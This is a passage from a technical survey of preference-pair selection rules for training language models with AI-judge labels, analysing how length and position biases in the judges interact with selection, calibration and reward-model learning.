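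- DeltaUCB involves no chance. It looks for the largest difference between the top of one range and the bottom of another, which is 4.2, for A and C.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome the ensemble can say least about. That is C and D, since D's chance of beating C could be anything from 38% to 97%.
- MaxMin ignores the predictions. The judge scores all 30 answers, and the rule keeps the best and the worst.

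DRTS, DeltaUCB and MaxMin are forms of decisive-pair selection. DTS comes from research on finding the best of several options with few trials. It produces close pairs only because the leading candidates tend to be about equally good.

The judge is Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It scores each answer separately, so it can't have a position bias, and gives scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, the pipeline averages the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and then it averages the four results. The answer with the higher average wins, however small its lead. Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score without writing out its reasoning first, because reasoning made its scores overconfident. With reasoning, the judge put all its probability on a single score for every quality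 of both answers on 88% of prompts, which made ties common.

Melikidze and colleagues also anticipated that the judge might mark down answers that admit doubt. They therefore dropped an instruction from an earlier pipeline that sometimes told the answering models to state how confident they were. This probably helped, but it removes only one source of hedged answers and doesn't show how the judge treats the rest.

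### How much the rules gained

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table gives the judge's average scores for the selected answers and the gains over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 0.506. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

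| Rule | What it pairs | Mean score, chosen / rejected | Mean gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.52 / 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four | The best of four random answers and one of the other three | 4.75 / 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst | 4.75 / 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
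| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that the ranges allow | 4.71 / 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DTS | Two likely best answers | 4.86 / 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | The least predictable pair | 3.67 / 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | 4.55 / 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The rules that pair a good answer with a bad one clearly worked best for DPO. DTS found better answers than random sampling but trained a worse model, presumably because the two answers it paired were too similar for the model to learn much from them. InfoMax mostly picked small, older models, whose erratic answers are hardest to predict.

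About half of DRTS's gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. DRTS gained 0.259 there and random pairs gained 0.077. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, DRTS gained 0.083, random pairs 0.036 and DTS 0.019. The rules therefore rank in the same order without the AI-judged benchmark, but DRTS's lead is smaller. Five repeat runs of DRTS averaged a gain of 0.114, somewhat below the figure in the table.

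The advantage also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length, random pairs gained 0.166, while DRTS and the best-of-four rule each gained 0.181. A lead of 0.081 over random pairs under DPO shrank to 0.015 under SimPO. The case for large gaps is also weaker for reward models. DRTS's repeat runs averaged +0.277 on RewardBench 2, about the same as the single run with random pairs, although DeltaUCB beat random pairs on all four collections of prompts.

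The large gaps come from weak models, which DRTS needs to supply bad answers. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, DRTS's gain after DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.073 with only the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. DeltaQwen goes further by always preferring the large model's answer, and it had the highest DPO score in the table without using a judge. A weak model's answers are less accurate, but they may also be shorter, plainer or less confident, and DPO can learn any difference that separates chosen from rejected answers.

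Melikidze and colleagues report neither the length of the selected answers nor any test of whether the judge favoured its own model family. The missing test matters because eight of the 30 models are Qwen models, including the judge itself, and the ensemble's features come from a reward model built on Qwen. They plot how often each model supplied the chosen and the rejected answer, but a high count for a Qwen model could reflect either quality or favouritism. They warn in their impact statement that the method may amplify a judge's biases, but their experiments don't show whether it did.

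One side experiment suggests that a judge's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its labels are for training. A specialized reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, against 0.744 for the Qwen judge. Yet in early trials its labels produced clearly worse models, a result Melikidze and colleagues don't explain.

### The case for small gaps

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion about the gap in implicit reward. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a first round of DPO, had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and selected pairs before any labelling. In one version, they took the pair with the largest or smallest gap from the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. In the other, they took one random pair per prompt and kept those with the largest or smallest gaps across all prompts. In both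 versions, small-gap pairs worked better than random pairs, and random pairs worked better than large-gap pairs.

In the second version, adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest gaps to the other 15,000 improved the trained model, but adding the 5,000 with the largest gaps to the rest made it worse. Over three rounds of selection and training, the model trained on small-gap pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

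When pairs were picked within each prompt, this learner correctly predicted the winner for 55% of the smallest-gap pairs and 63% of the largest-gap pairs. By the measure used earlier, large gaps were therefore a worse choice than near-ties. The difference is not huge, because at 63% accuracy the average correction weight must be between 0.37 and 0.5. Yang, Cui and colleagues attribute Muldrew and colleagues' opposite result to starting with an untrained learner and a few hundred labels, a setting where large gradients can change the model quickly.

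The disagreement with Melikidze and colleagues probably comes from the pool of answers. All eight answers came from the Llama model, so even the largest predicted gap may have been between two similar answers. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a large gap usually meant one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and the advantage of large gaps nearly vanished without the weak models. The predictors also differ. A learner's implicit reward is a poor way to find real differences in quality if it is right 63% of the time at its most confident.

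There is a theoretical argument for small gaps as well. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, assume that the aim is to predict the winner of every pair correctly with as few labels as possible. For each pair, the learner has a confidence interval for the log-odds. If the whole interval lies above zero, the learner already knows the winner, and narrowing the interval further is a waste of money. If the interval includes zero, the winner is still in doubt. Classical experimental designs consider only the width of the intervals, but Zhao and Jun choose labels to reduce the largest value of

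uncertainty about the gap / |gap|

across all pairs. In the four-answer example this ratio is highest for A and B, the pair with a predicted gap of only 0.2. The pair that DeltaUCB picks, A and C, has the lowest ratio, because the ranges already show that A will win. InfoMax, which also sounds like a rule for doubtful cases, picks C and D. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against close-pair selection.

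The two sides partly address different questions. A pair with an easily predicted winner adds little information for training a reward model, but it may still help train a language model to write more like the winner. Zhao and Jun also assume that the verdicts follow the true preferences. If the judge is biased, two answers can look tied when one is clearly better, and the rule can then treat their order as uncertain. Some information-based designs, including Du and colleagues', do allow for the judge's bias.

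### The quality of the chosen answer

A third view is that the gap matters less than how good the chosen answer is. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied one side of the pair at a time. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a statistical correction for length. When the worst answer was always rejected, raising the chosen answer from second-worst to best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, raising the rejected answer from worst to second-best reduced the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

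Selecting for a large gap often raises the quality of the chosen answer too, so Pan and colleagues also held the chosen answers fixed and changed only the rejected ones. Nearly halving the average gap, from 3.54 to 1.92 on the reward model's scale, reduced the win rate from 33.0% to 31.6%. In another comparison, more than tripling the gap raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Changing the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant moved the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

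Their explanation starts from the model that would minimize the DPO loss exactly, if chosen and rejected answers were drawn independently. Its probability of giving an answer is proportional to

π_ref × (π_chosen / π_rejected)^(1/β)

where π_ref and β are the same as in DPO's implicit reward, and π_chosen and π_rejected are the answer's frequencies among the chosen and rejected answers. If the two frequencies are equal everywhere, the model learns nothing. Once they differ enough, making the rejected answers still worse mostly changes the ratio for answers that are rare among the chosen ones, and the model would seldom give those answers anyway. The ratio is also indifferent to why an answer was chosen. With β at 0.1, a kind of answer that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes about a thousand times more likely relative to other answers. Real training stops far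 short of this, but it goes in the same direction, whether the cause is accuracy or length.

The poor result for DTS fits this account, since its chosen and rejected answers were nearly equal in quality, but the results for best-of-four and DRTS do not. Their chosen answers had the same average score, 4.75, and only their rejected answers differed, averaging 3.81 for best-of-four and 1.97 for DRTS. According to Pan and colleagues this should have made little difference, yet DRTS gained 0.127 and best-of-four gained 0.036. The Qwen judge's scores bunch near the top of the scale, so the chosen answers may differ in quality despite their equal averages. When the rejected answers come from much weaker models, the gap between chosen and rejected answers may also matter more than Pan and colleagues found.

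In both studies, "quality" means a score from a model. If that model scores answers higher for being longer, a rule that favors the best chosen answers will also favor longer ones.

### Selecting before judging and filtering afterwards

DRTS and MaxMin use the judge at different stages, though they look alike in the table. DRTS selects two answers using predicted rewards, and the judge then scores only those two. With MaxMin, the judge scores all 30 answers before 28 are discarded, so it needs fifteen times as many scores. The two rules also let through different errors.

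DRTS selects answers before the judge scores them, so an error in scoring one answer can't affect its selection unless the error follows a pattern that the ensemble could learn from earlier verdicts. MaxMin selects the answers with the highest and lowest scores, so a large accidental error makes an answer more likely to be picked. The average scores of its picks, 4.93 and 1.61, are therefore probably more extreme than the answers' quality warrants, and many pipelines repeat this selection over several rounds. DRTS is less protected against systematic bias. If the judge consistently rewards length, the ensemble can learn to predict that reward and select on it before the judge scores either answer.

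A filter can also select verdicts that seem wrong. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses datasets that already have labels. Its gap is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, computed with a separate model that has already been through preference training, so it can be negative. The method ranks pairs from the lowest gap up and keeps the first 10%. The paper describes this as selecting small gaps, which seems to align it with Yang, Cui and colleagues, but the ranking puts a pair with a gap of −4 ahead of one with a gap of 0.1, which is the real near-tie. If the separate model gives the rejected answer the higher reward in more than a tenth of the pairs, which seems likely, all the pairs kept will come from that group.

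Their theoretical argument doesn't cover this case. It shows that the correction is largest at a gap of zero if negative gaps are excluded, and they call negative gaps undesirable because such gaps indicate that the preference is reversed. In practice, their rule comes closer to Muldrew and colleagues' aim of finding pairs on which a model is confidently wrong. Because the pairs are already labeled, the rule no longer has to guess which ones those are.

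Models trained with DPO on the selected tenth of each of four datasets had length-corrected win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and roughly equal to or better than models trained on the full data. Selection also improved reward models. On the Skywork dataset, the reward model trained on the selected tenth scored 0.759 on the original RewardBench, against 0.719 for a random tenth and 0.781 for the full set. On reasoning questions, though, it scored much lower than the model trained on the full set, at 0.61 against 0.84.

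The filter cannot distinguish a wrong label from a confident mistake by the filtering model. Three of the four datasets have automatically generated preferences, so the filter could concentrate labelling errors in the tenth of the data it keeps. Training on this tenth helped, which suggests that most of the labels were sound, but GPT-4o judged the DPO results and may share some of the labellers' preferences. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a biased selector model can pass its limitations on to the selected data, but they did not check the selected labels against human judgment.

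They found that the selected answers, both chosen and rejected, were about 7% longer than the dataset's average. This is unsurprising, because an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and a sum with more terms can grow larger in either direction. Yang, Cui and colleagues likewise found that dividing by length considerably changed the ranking of pairs across their collection. Length does not fully explain the filter's success. A reward model trained on the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs, chosen without any information about which pairs were difficult, scored 0.730, more than a quarter of the way from the random tenth's score to the selected tenth's.

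## How selection changes the weight of the judge's errors

A selection rule changes how often each kind of comparison appears in the data, and therefore how much each kind of error counts. It usually doesn't change the judge's verdict on any given comparison, but the change in frequencies alone can make a good judge little better than a coin flip.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect with judges that compare answers to questions about images. These judges tended to prefer the more informative answer even when it contradicted the image. In the original benchmark, 32% of pairs were misleading, meaning that the more informative answer was the worse one, and the better judges were right more than 65% of the time. When Zou and colleagues discarded pairs until 50% were misleading, accuracy fell to about 55%, although the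 judges and the remaining answers were unchanged. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower on the misleading pairs than on the rest. Its overall accuracy was 66%, which implies about 85% on the ordinary pairs and 26% on the misleading ones. A selection rule that raised the share of misleading pairs to 80% would therefore cut its accuracy to 38%.

A bias can also be invisible in one set of comparisons and large in another. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, which has a subset of natural pairs and several adversarial subsets. On the natural pairs, the judge preferred the longer answer 55% of the time and the human labels favoured it 56% of the time, so a developer who validated the judge there would have found no length bias. On one adversarial subset, the judge preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, but the human labels favoured it only 13% of the time. The judge's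 agreement with the human labels fell from 94% on the natural pairs to 58% on this subset. The benchmark's designers chose the adversarial pairs to fool judges. An ordinary selection rule would probably cause a smaller drop, but it could do so unintentionally.

### The reweighting identity

Du and colleagues express this effect as an equation. For a comparison z, let δ(z) be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability. Let X(z) be the first answer's features minus the second's, where features are the properties the reward model can use, such as length. The product δ(z)X(z) shows which way the judge's error pushes the reward model. If the judge overrates the longer answer, the product for length is positive whichever answer comes first, because swapping the answers reverses the signs of both factors.

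Let b be the average of this product over many comparisons. Write b_ν for the average over the reference distribution ν and b_ξ for the average over the selected distribution ξ. Then

b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(z) − 1) δ(z) X(z)]

E_ν is an average over the reference distribution, and ω(z) is a comparison's frequency in the selected distribution divided by its frequency in the reference distribution. With random sampling, ω is 1 everywhere and the last term is zero. A comparison that the rule picks twice as often as chance has an ω of 2, and one that it never picks has an ω of 0. The identity holds for any pattern of judge errors, as long as every comparison that the rule can select can also occur in the reference distribution.

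Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and short answers to chat questions. The average of δX for length is +0.2 on coding and −0.2 on chat, and a random sample contains equal numbers of each, so b_ν is zero. If a selection rule takes 80% of its comparisons from coding, ω is 1.6 for coding and 0.4 for chat. The reweighting term is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−0.2) = 0.12. The selected data now have a net bias towards length, though the judge's behaviour on each kind of question has not changed.

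This product is averaged because its average determines the weights the reward model learns. Logistic regression stops adjusting a feature's weight when the prediction errors, multiplied by the difference in that feature, average to zero. With human labels, this happens at the weights that describe human preferences, but with the judge's labels the average at those weights is b_ξ, so the fit moves away from them. Du and colleagues show that the distance it moves is b_ξ divided by the curvature of the loss (or, with several features, multiplied by the inverse of a matrix). Small errors that consistently favour length can therefore do more harm than large errors that are unrelated to the features.

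### Why calibration does not carry over

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match human choices on average. Among the comparisons in which it gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should choose that answer 70% of the time. Developers can adjust a judge's probabilities until this holds on a random sample, but large errors in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average.

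The judge from the earlier examples adds 1.5 to an answer's log-odds for each extra unit of length. It might give its favoured answer a 73% chance in two kinds of pairs. In the first, the favoured answer is better by 2.5 log-odds but one unit shorter, and people choose it 92% of the time. In the second, it is worse by 0.5 but one unit longer, and people choose it 38% of the time. If a random sample is 65% the first kind and 35% the second, people choose the favoured answer 73% of the time overall, so the judge is calibrated. If a rule then selects only pairs in which the favoured answer is longer, the judge still gives that answer a 73% chance, but people choose it only 38% of the time.

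Even in the random sample, this judge overrates longer answers and underrates shorter ones. So b_ν is above zero despite the calibration, which Du and colleagues warn can happen.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a calibration error within a group of comparisons, such as those in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. It proves that a judge can be calibrated overall and still be biased within a group. Suppose people always prefer the first answer in half of all comparisons and never in the other half, while the judge gives it a 50% chance every time. The judge is calibrated on the whole set but wrong by 50 percentage points on any selection from just one half.

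A change in the mix of cases also affects judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and fails 80% of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, 80% of those it passes are correct. If only a fifth are correct, only 50% of those it passes are. A correction that still assumes 80% will be wrong for the new mix. This assumes that the judge's two rates stay fixed, which is reasonable if only the share of correct answers changes. Selecting answers by length or predicted reward can change the rates themselves, so even a correction that accounts for the new share can fail.

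Leaderboards can have the same problem without any selection rule, because two models' answers already follow different distributions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same calibration to both models can give the estimated difference between them the wrong sign, with high apparent confidence. The paper includes a real example of this reversal on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions.

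Yang, Hou and Yang recommend reporting bias separately for each slice of the data, even when the judge is accurate. A developer can use these figures to predict the effect of a new mix of slices, as with GPT-4o above, but only if the selected comparisons within each slice resemble the ones the developer tested.

### An example with three kinds of pairs

An example with invented numbers can show when selection helps and when it hurts. Suppose one answer in every comparison is better by 1 on the log-odds scale. The better answer is one unit longer in a third of comparisons, equally long in a third, and one unit shorter in a third. The length bonus c is 1.5.

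The judge's log-odds of picking the better answer are 2.5 when that answer is longer, 1 when the lengths are equal and −0.5 when it is shorter. The judge is therefore right 92%, 73% and 38% of the time, or 68% overall. Without the bias, it would be right 73% of the time.

Decisive-pair selection improves the labels. The judge is right on 92% of the most decisive third, which consists of the pairs in which the better answer is longer, and on 83% of the most decisive two thirds. The labels get much worse with close-pair selection, because the least decisive third consists of the pairs in which the better answer is shorter, and the judge is right on only 38% of those. In these pairs, the effects of quality and length on the verdict nearly cancel, so the judge finds a near-tie where people see a clear difference. A rule that selects uncertain verdicts will therefore collect such pairs.

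When c rises to 3, the log-odds become 4, 1 and −2, and overall accuracy falls to 61%. The pairs in which the better answer is shorter have a decisiveness of 2, so they rank above the equal-length pairs, which have a decisiveness of 1. Keeping the most decisive two thirds now reduces accuracy from 61% to 55%. The least decisive third consists of the equal-length pairs, on which the judge is right 73% of the time, so close-pair selection becomes the better policy.

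| Length bonus c | Right when better answer is longer | Equal length | Shorter | All pairs | Most decisive two thirds | Least decisive third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 73% | 62% | 72% | 77% | 62% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 70% | 81% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 73% | 38% | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% | 12% | 61% | 55% | 73% |

The switch happens when c is twice the quality gap g. An equal-length pair has a decisiveness of g. If the better answer is one unit shorter and c is larger than g, the decisiveness is c − g, which exceeds g once c is more than 2g. If the lengths differ by several units, the total bonus has to exceed 2g.

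The quality gap in this example is always 1, but real pools contain a range of gaps. If half of the pairs have a gap of 3 instead, with c still at 3, the judge is right on 71% of all pairs and on 76% of the most decisive two thirds. Most of the decisive verdicts now come from pairs with a large quality gap or pairs in which quality and length favor the same answer. Selecting decisive pairs therefore makes the labels worse than a random sample's only if the bias is large relative to the bigger quality gaps in the pool, not just the typical one. That is less likely in a pool like that of Melikidze and colleagues, with answers from 30 models of very different ability, than in one where a single model wrote every answer. Large differences in length would make it more likely in either pool.

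### How real models compare with the example

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has almost the same design. For each prompt, it has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. Of the nine possible pairings per prompt, the correct answer has the richer style in three, the incorrect answer does in three, and the styles match in three. When the incorrect answer had the richer style, even a leading reward model of the time chose correctly in only 46.6% of cases.

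Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report similar results in *Patterning in Practice* for a newer reward model, which they built from Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on the Skywork preference data. It was right 87.6% of the time when style favoured the correct answer, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when style favoured the incorrect answer, for an overall score of 66.9%. These figures are close to the 92%, 73%, 38% and 68% in the example with c at 1.5. On the log-odds scale, they correspond to a quality gap of about 0.9 and a style bonus of about 1.1, which is more than the gap but less than twice it. Like the earlier conversions from win rates to log-odds, this one is rough.

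A bonus can still be far more than twice the gap in individual cases. Liu, Yao and colleagues give three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct sentence scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague closing phrase to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Ranking by score gap therefore puts the misjudged pair (0.18) well ahead of the correctly judged one (0.01), though a decisive-pair rule might skip both because 0.18 is still a small gap.

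The size of the bonus depends heavily on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers to factual questions, some of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. The fitted bonus for these clauses was between 0.98 and 1.78 for five cheap judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. These coefficients depend on a modelling assumption about how much of the apparent quality is real, so they are useful for comparing judges but not as absolute measures of the bonus. They still suggest that a selection rule that is safe with an expensive judge may be unsafe with the cheap one a developer uses to label a million pairs.

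### What the reward model learns from the selected pairs

Cleaner labels don't guarantee a less biased reward model. In the example with c at 1.5, 92% of the labels in the most decisive third are right, but the better answer is also the longer one in every pair. A reward model with one weight for quality and one for length fits these labels best when its weights add up to 2.5, but the data don't determine how to divide that total. If training starts from zero, each weight ends up at 1.25. If length is easier to detect than quality, as seems likely in practice, length may get nearly all of the total.

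A random sample contains all three kinds of pairs, which is enough to determine both weights. The reward model would learn a weight of 1 for quality and 1.5 for length, the same weights that make up the judge's apparent quality. The selected third can therefore produce a lower length weight than a random sample would (1.25 instead of 1.5), but it always hides the confound. A developer who inspects the selected labels would find few mistakes and could not tell from the pairs whether the model had learned quality or length.

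Selection can also increase the share of wrong labels without changing what the reward model learns. With c at 3, 45% of the labels in the most decisive two thirds of pairs are wrong. But the better answer is longer in some of these pairs and shorter in others, which is enough variety to determine both weights. They come out as 1 and 3, the same as in a random sample.

That result depends on the reward model having a feature that captures the bias. If it had only the quality feature, the judge's length errors would distort the quality weight, whose true value is 1. With c at 1.5, a random sample would give 0.74, and the least decisive third would give −0.5, so the reward model would learn to prefer worse answers. Real reward models can represent length easily, but probably not every feature that affects a judge. Close-pair selection is likely to do the most damage through biases that the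 reward model can't represent. In a test by Du and colleagues with real judges, a close-pair rule led to nearly three times as much regret (the loss from acting on the wrong preferences) as random selection.

Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that the weights on the pairs matter even when the labels stay the same. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the reward model's errors on the three kinds of RM-Bench pairings. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse when style favours the correct answer and better when it favours the incorrect one, and retrained the model with them. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the incorrect answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it favoured the correct one, while the overall score hardly changed. By the same rough conversion as before, the style bonus fell from about 1.1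 to about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues chose the weights and measured the result on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. But the experiment shows that reweighting alone can remove most of a learned bias. A selection rule that happened to favour the opposite pairs could presumably strengthen such a bias, although they did not test this.

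Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's can easily favour those opposite pairs by accident. Liu, Yao and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks for building pairs this way, because a reward model can do well on them by recognising the strong model's style. The selection rules that worked best for DPO in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments mostly produce such pairs, so the same objection applies to the resulting training data.

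Du and colleagues also prove that choosing pairs that seem informative can cause this problem. In a case with two kinds of pairs, a rule that ignores the judge's bias selects only the kind that seems more informative. But for those pairs, a change in human preferences would have the same effect on the verdicts as a change in the judge's bias, so the judge's labels add nothing to what is known about human preferences.

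### Position

Position bias is easier to neutralise than length bias because the developer can put the answers in a random order. The judge is still somewhat less accurate than it would be without the bias. Suppose the quality gap is 1, there is no length bias, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. It is right 88% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%, against 73% without position bias. The extra errors behave much like random error, so more comparisons can make up for them.

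This precaution matters for better judges too. Among the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested, the position term ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, which strongly favoured the second answer, to +1.74 for a small DeepSeek coding model. It was +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had almost no bias towards the extra clauses. The Opus figures come from a single pool of 30 answers. Unlike the bonus for those clauses, the position term doesn't depend on a modelling assumption, because the judges saw every pair in both orders.

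The balance disappears if the selection rule also chooses the order. Suppose c is 1.5, the position term is 1, and the better answer is one unit shorter. The judge's log-odds for the better answer are 0.5 if it comes first and −1.5 if it comes second, so the judge is right 62% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second, or 40% on average if the order is random. A decisive-pair rule would put the better answer second, because −1.5 is further from zero, and accuracy would fall to 18%. In general, such a rule gives the favoured slot to the answer already predicted to win, so the position bias reinforces the prediction even when it is wrong.

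A close-pair rule does the reverse and gives the favoured slot to the expected loser. This would raise accuracy to 62% in the same pair, but in an equal-length pair it would lower accuracy from 69% with a random order to 50%. Xu and colleagues let their selection rule, which prioritises uncertain verdicts, choose both the pair and the order, and they acknowledge that it may exploit the position term in this way. Their statistical model includes that term, so it can subtract the effect afterwards. An ordinary reward model scores each answer without information about its slot, so it would attribute the advantage to the answer itself. A developer using one should let the rule choose only the pair and should randomise the order. Xu and colleagues point out that the rule should then rate each pair by its average information over the two orders.

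Selecting close pairs can make position bias a serious problem even with balanced orders, because near-ties are the pairs that position is most likely to decide. Few consistent verdicts may be left. Zarei and colleagues looked for sets of three length-matched summaries of the same article in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. For the combinations of judge and prompt layout with the strongest position bias, only 117 to 161 of the 800 sets qualified.

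### Selection bias with perfect labels

Selection can distort training even if every label is correct. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, analyse this problem for learning in general, without AI judges. A model trained on selected examples minimizes its average error on those examples, not on the whole pool. The difference matters most for a model too simple to fit every example. In their linear regression experiment, the selection rule picked too many unusual points, and the fitted line tilted towards them.

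The example with three kinds of pairs shows how this bias differs from the judge's own. Suppose people label every comparison, so δ is zero and both terms of the identity vanish, but the rule selects only pairs in which the better answer is longer. The reward model's two weights now have to add up to 1, and training from zero would give 0.5 to quality and 0.5 to length, so the model would learn a preference for length that no judge or person has.

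Farquhar and colleagues correct for selection by giving each selected example a weight that depends on the probability with which the rule picked it. When the rule selects only a small part of the pool, the weight is close to

1 / (number of remaining examples × probability of picking this one)

An example that was five times as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about 0.2, and one that was a fifth as likely gets a weight of about 5. The method works fully only if every example in the pool has some chance of being picked. Muldrew and colleagues' rule always takes the 128 pairs with the largest gaps, so no weights can make up for the pairs it never picks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking examples at random a small fraction of the time, or turning the rule's scores into selection probabilities.

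With an AI judge, the weights effectively set ω back to 1. This removes the reweighting term from the identity but leaves b_ν, the bias the judge would have on a random sample. In the example where c is 1.5, a perfectly reweighted dataset would still give the reward model a length weight of 1.5.

Removing the selection bias doesn't always improve the model either. The weights improved linear regression but made neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the selection bias had partly cancelled the bias from overfitting. Their selection rule favoured difficult examples, which makes a model's average error look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. Decisive-pair selection favours predictable examples, which should also make the error look too low. The two biases would then add up, and the case for correcting the selection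 bias would probably be stronger.

This trade-off does not arise when evaluating a finished model, because there is no training and so no overfitting to offset. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the weights do little harm in this setting and usually help. The same should hold for a model's win rate when a selection rule has chosen the comparisons.

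## Why more comparisons cannot separate quality from bias

Farquhar and colleagues' weights can undo the effect of selection, but they don't remove the judge's own length bonus from the data. Xu and colleagues show that this bonus can't be estimated from the verdicts and subtracted, however many comparisons there are, when each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. This setup is very common.

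### Ranking by wins

The task is to find the k best answers in a pool. The usual method is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, so that an answer's score depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. As comparisons accumulate, these scores converge to apparent quality, because each win probability corresponds to exactly one gap in score, so scores that reproduce the judge's win rates must have the same gaps as apparent quality. A longer answer therefore ends up above a better one whenever the length bonus exceeds the quality gap. If only the better one belongs in the top k, the selection is wrong, and more comparisons do not correct it.

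Xu and colleagues tested this on pools of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contains six statements drawn from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Exactly five answers in each pool are entirely true. In about half the answers, every statement has one of the empty, authoritative-sounding clauses described earlier. Recall is the share of the five entirely true answers that a method puts in its top five, and random picks would score 0.17 on average.

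With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and verdicts on all 870 ordered pairs, ranking by wins had a recall of 0.50. After 120 comparisons, a selection rule designed to find the top five did almost no better (0.51) than rotating through the pairs (0.50).

### Moving credit from quality to length

Let θ be an answer's quality and x its length. Leaving out the position term, the log-odds that the judge prefers A to B are θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B). Now add δx to the quality of every answer, for any number δ, and lower c by δ:

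(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B)

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before.

In the earlier example, A has quality 2, B has quality 1 and is one unit longer, and c is 1.5. The judge's log-odds for A are −0.5. They would also be −0.5 if B had quality 2.5 and the judge had no length bias, or if B had quality 0 and c were 2.5. We therefore can't determine from the judge's verdicts whether the judge is biased or B is the better answer.

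A selection rule can't separate quality from bias, because it only changes which comparisons the judge sees. If two explanations give the same probability to every verdict on every possible comparison, they also give the same probability to any collection of verdicts, however the rule chose the comparisons. Repeating comparisons, swapping the order of the answers or comparing only answers of equal length doesn't help either.

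The position term can be separated from quality because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, gives the general condition for this separation, using home advantage in sport as the main example. Teams play both at home and away, so the home advantage can be estimated from their results. An attribute that a team has in every match can't be separated from its merit in this way.

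This may seem to contradict the earlier example in which a reward model learned separate weights for quality and length from a random sample. That reward model had a feature that measured quality. Here nobody has measured it, and each answer's quality is a free number that can absorb any effect of length. (Models in which answers share features can escape the result if human labels are also present.)

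Xu and colleagues confirmed the algebra on real verdicts. They fixed c at a range of values, refitted the qualities each time, and recorded the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. In all 48 pools, the log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places whatever the value of c. This remained true when the number of comparisons per pool rose 26-fold, from 240 to 6,320. The algebra guaranteed this result, so it is more a check on the calculation than a discovery about judges. They also say that the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician. They object that people who debias AI judges report the length coefficient as if they had measured it.

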